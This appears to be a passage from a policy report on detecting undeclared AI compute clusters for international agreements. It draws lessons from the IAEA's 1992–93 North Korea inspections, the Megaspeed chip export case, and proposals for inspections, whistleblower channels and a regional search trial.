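Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Commerce Department investigators had been working on the Megaspeed case for months when their inquiry suddenly stopped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) instead attributes the pause to the Justice Department's request, and says that no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported as of 11 November. Both accounts could be partly right. By 17 November the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's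 *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. However, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that the company kept importing Nvidia hardware. The comparison identified a company worth investigating, but it has not yet located the missing chips and did not stop the supply.

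### North Korea, 1992–93

The best-documented case of this whole sequence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea sent the agency its first declaration of nuclear material in May 1992. The declaration listed a small amount of plutonium, which *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) puts at less than 100 grams. North Korea declared that all of it came from a single reprocessing campaign in 1990. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel and leaves radioactive waste behind.

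Inspectors took samples of both the plutonium and the waste. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reports that inconsistencies began to emerge that July. The plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993) that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match". There had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere, but the samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

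This was equivalent to an unaccounted-for remainder, and the agency still needed somewhere to look. Waste was a better target than the plutonium itself because, as Blix explained, a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

Another government had told the agency about possible waste sites, and in September 1992 North Korea let agency officials visit two of them. The officials concluded that one was unrelated to nuclear work. The other looked like a one-storey building containing military equipment, but satellite images taken during its construction later revealed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. More images that autumn showed people covering another likely waste site with earth, erasing the road to it and planting trees.

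North Korea refused further access, objecting that the sites were military and that the IAEA had relied on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that it could not ignore the images because its own samples had already given it reason to doubt the declaration. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection of the two sites, which its agreement with North Korea allowed when the available information was inadequate. Fischer describes this as the IAEA's first attempt to use that right at an undeclared location.

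North Korea rejected the request and gave notice on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which invited North Korea to comply. A 1994 deal between North Korea and the United States eased the crisis but postponed access to the suspect sites for years. At the end of 1995, the agency still could not verify that the original declaration was complete.

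Detection worked well in this case. An accounting mismatch and satellite images, which were unlikely to share an error, led to two specific places, but the agency failed to get inside them.

Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's earlier system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, most famously in Iraq. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failures, though it has faced few known attempts to cheat. Inspectors depend heavily on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites.

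### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The mix of isotopes in North Korea's nuclear waste physically recorded what its technicians had done, and they could not change it afterwards. Chips emit no radiation and carry no comparable record of their use. A chip used for three months on a forbidden training run looks the same as one used for three months to recommend films. If the operator erases the data before an inspector arrives, the inspector may be able to show that the chips were unregistered, but not what they were used for.

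Chip accounting is also much less precise than nuclear accounting. IAEA laboratories measured North Korea's plutonium themselves, while the number of chips unaccounted for today is an estimate that could be off by a million even if no one has hidden any.

The lawful uses of AI chips are a bigger difficulty. Undeclared plutonium had few innocent explanations in a country that had promised to declare it all, but millions of AI chips belong to companies that have never had a duty to register them. Those companies use the chips for search engines, drug research and customer service. A warehouse of unregistered chips may only mean that a reseller handled its paperwork badly.

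Heat from chips is comparable to nuclear waste in that both take up far more room than their source. Unlike the waste, which remains for centuries, the heat stops when the operator turns the chips off, leaving only the cooling equipment.

Time may matter most. Seven months passed between the first inconsistencies and the request for a special inspection, and a developer could complete two 90-day training runs in that time. Unlike plutonium, the finished model can then be copied elsewhere, so finding the cluster late might achieve very little.

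Chips are easier to track than plutonium in two respects. A cluster of 5,000 H100s fills 625 servers and needs several megawatts while it runs, so it is much harder to hide than a fist-sized lump of plutonium. Almost all advanced chips also start in a few factories, whereas North Korea made its own plutonium. Baker thinks that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than ones that nuclear agreements have managed. However, states currently give AI security a lower priority than nuclear security, so they are probably less willing to accept costly inspections.

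### After an alarm

Most alarms about undeclared compute will probably have innocent explanations. Blix told the Security Council that errors in nuclear declarations were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up. At a declared data centre, high power use could come from a heatwave, another tenant or a hall full of ordinary servers. Missing chips could be in storage or on a lorry, or someone could have mistyped a serial number.

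A domestic regulator can check many of these without a formal inspection. Utilities already follow up unusual loads this way. In Russia, residents whose flat uses more than 30 to 40 per cent of their building's electricity can expect a visit from an inspector, according to Parshall. The utility in Chelan County, Washington, fined or disconnected customers who exceeded the capacity of their connection, without having to prove that they were mining cryptocurrency.

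A verifier needs a state's permission to inspect a site there. Blix first sought an informal visit because he thought North Korea would find it less dramatic than a special inspection. That was reasonable, but it gave North Korea months of warning. Scher and colleagues' 24-hour limit between request and access would leave little time to move hundreds of servers. A verifier could also schedule satellite passes for that day, since a sudden convoy of lorries would itself be evidence.

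The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest formal inspection powers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that it allows short-notice challenge inspections at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. No state has ever used this power. Confrontation may be part of the reason, as Fischer calls the IAEA's special inspections "very confrontational". A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing has offended another state and may have revealed how it gathers intelligence. Scher suggests a less political process in which an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would approve search warrants.

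#### What a refusal means

Baker and colleagues say that a verifier could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach. How strongly a refusal suggests a violation depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse.

To continue the invented example, suppose a guilty state would refuse 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 20 per cent of the time, because the building also holds military computers. A refusal then multiplies the odds by four. For a doubly flagged site, the chance of a hidden cluster rises from 3 per cent to about 10 per cent, so there is still probably no hidden cluster. If earlier evidence had already brought the chance to 50 per cent, a refusal would raise it to 80 per cent.

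Protecting the host's secrets would make refusals more informative. In April 1993 the IAEA told North Korea it was prepared to consider arrangements to protect any military aspects of the two sites. Inspectors at an AI site could similarly count chips and read serial numbers without looking at any data. If innocent states then refused only 5 per cent of the time, a refusal at the doubly flagged site would raise the chance of a hidden cluster there to about 32 per cent.

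An agreement that makes refusal a breach makes this calculation unnecessary, but it doesn't settle what happens after a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten expect discovered chips to be monitored or dismantled, but leave open what response would deter others. North Korea's case suggests this gap is serious, since the Security Council did little more than ask North Korea to comply.

#### Informants and intelligence

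Physical signals might narrow a verifier's search to 26 sites, and a single electrician who has worked in the right building could then identify it. Informants also fail for different reasons than satellites and meters do, since whether an employee reports a site has little to do with how its cooling equipment looks from above.

Scher would offer anonymous channels, money, and asylum for an informant's family. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three people reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The case ended in a $415 million settlement, of which they received $83 million. These informants worked at American companies and had American courts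 to protect them, so the programme's record is weak evidence of whether staff at a secret state project would come forward.

Intelligence agencies can look for the people and payments around a cluster as well as the cluster itself. Scher suggests watching for chip rentals, hiring and unusual purchases, and proposes sting operations against owners willing to rent chips to a secret project. But Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much physical trace. About half of the innovations used in two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

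A government that passes on a tip may be mistaken or pursuing its own quarrel, and it will seldom reveal its source. North Korea exploited this problem, but the IAEA had its own laboratory results to set beside the American images. An AI verifier would be in a similar position if it had its own chip count or meter reading, and in a much weaker one if it had only the tip.

Agreements can also protect the evidence. Scher points out that arms treaties from SALT I to New START authorised each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and forbade interference with that monitoring. Under a similar rule, covering a suspect site with earth and trees could itself be a violation.

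### Whether anyone has tested the combination

Nobody has published a test of the combined method on AI compute, though the idea is a few years old. In *Are you secretly training AI?*, Cankaya (2024) described possible ways to detect large covert training runs and aimed to show that detection was feasible in principle. Wasil and colleagues compared a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the others. This works only if the holes are in different places, which is what conditional independence requires. Koopmanschap and Barten list combined detection methods as future work.

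Researchers have tested only the separate parts, in some cases, such as Kimpson and colleagues' detector, on synthetic data.

Epoch AI has come closest to a combined search in practice, by mapping data centres from satellite images and permits. The Federation of American Scientists likewise treats imagery as independent information that can make existing records of data centres more credible. Both have shown that sources can be combined to describe a site that is already known.

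The Megaspeed case comes closest to a field trial of the mismatch test, but it too started with a known company, and no inspector has publicly reconciled the two counts. Intelligence agencies may have gone further, though Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what agencies can achieve by combining every method.

A regulator could run a trial without a treaty or a real violation. It could give a search team one region's chip delivery records, meter data and satellite images, but withhold the list of its data centres. The team would nominate sites for inspection, and the regulator would check them against the list. A trial in even one region would replace the invented 90, 80 and 5 per cent with measured figures, at least for operators who are not trying to hide.
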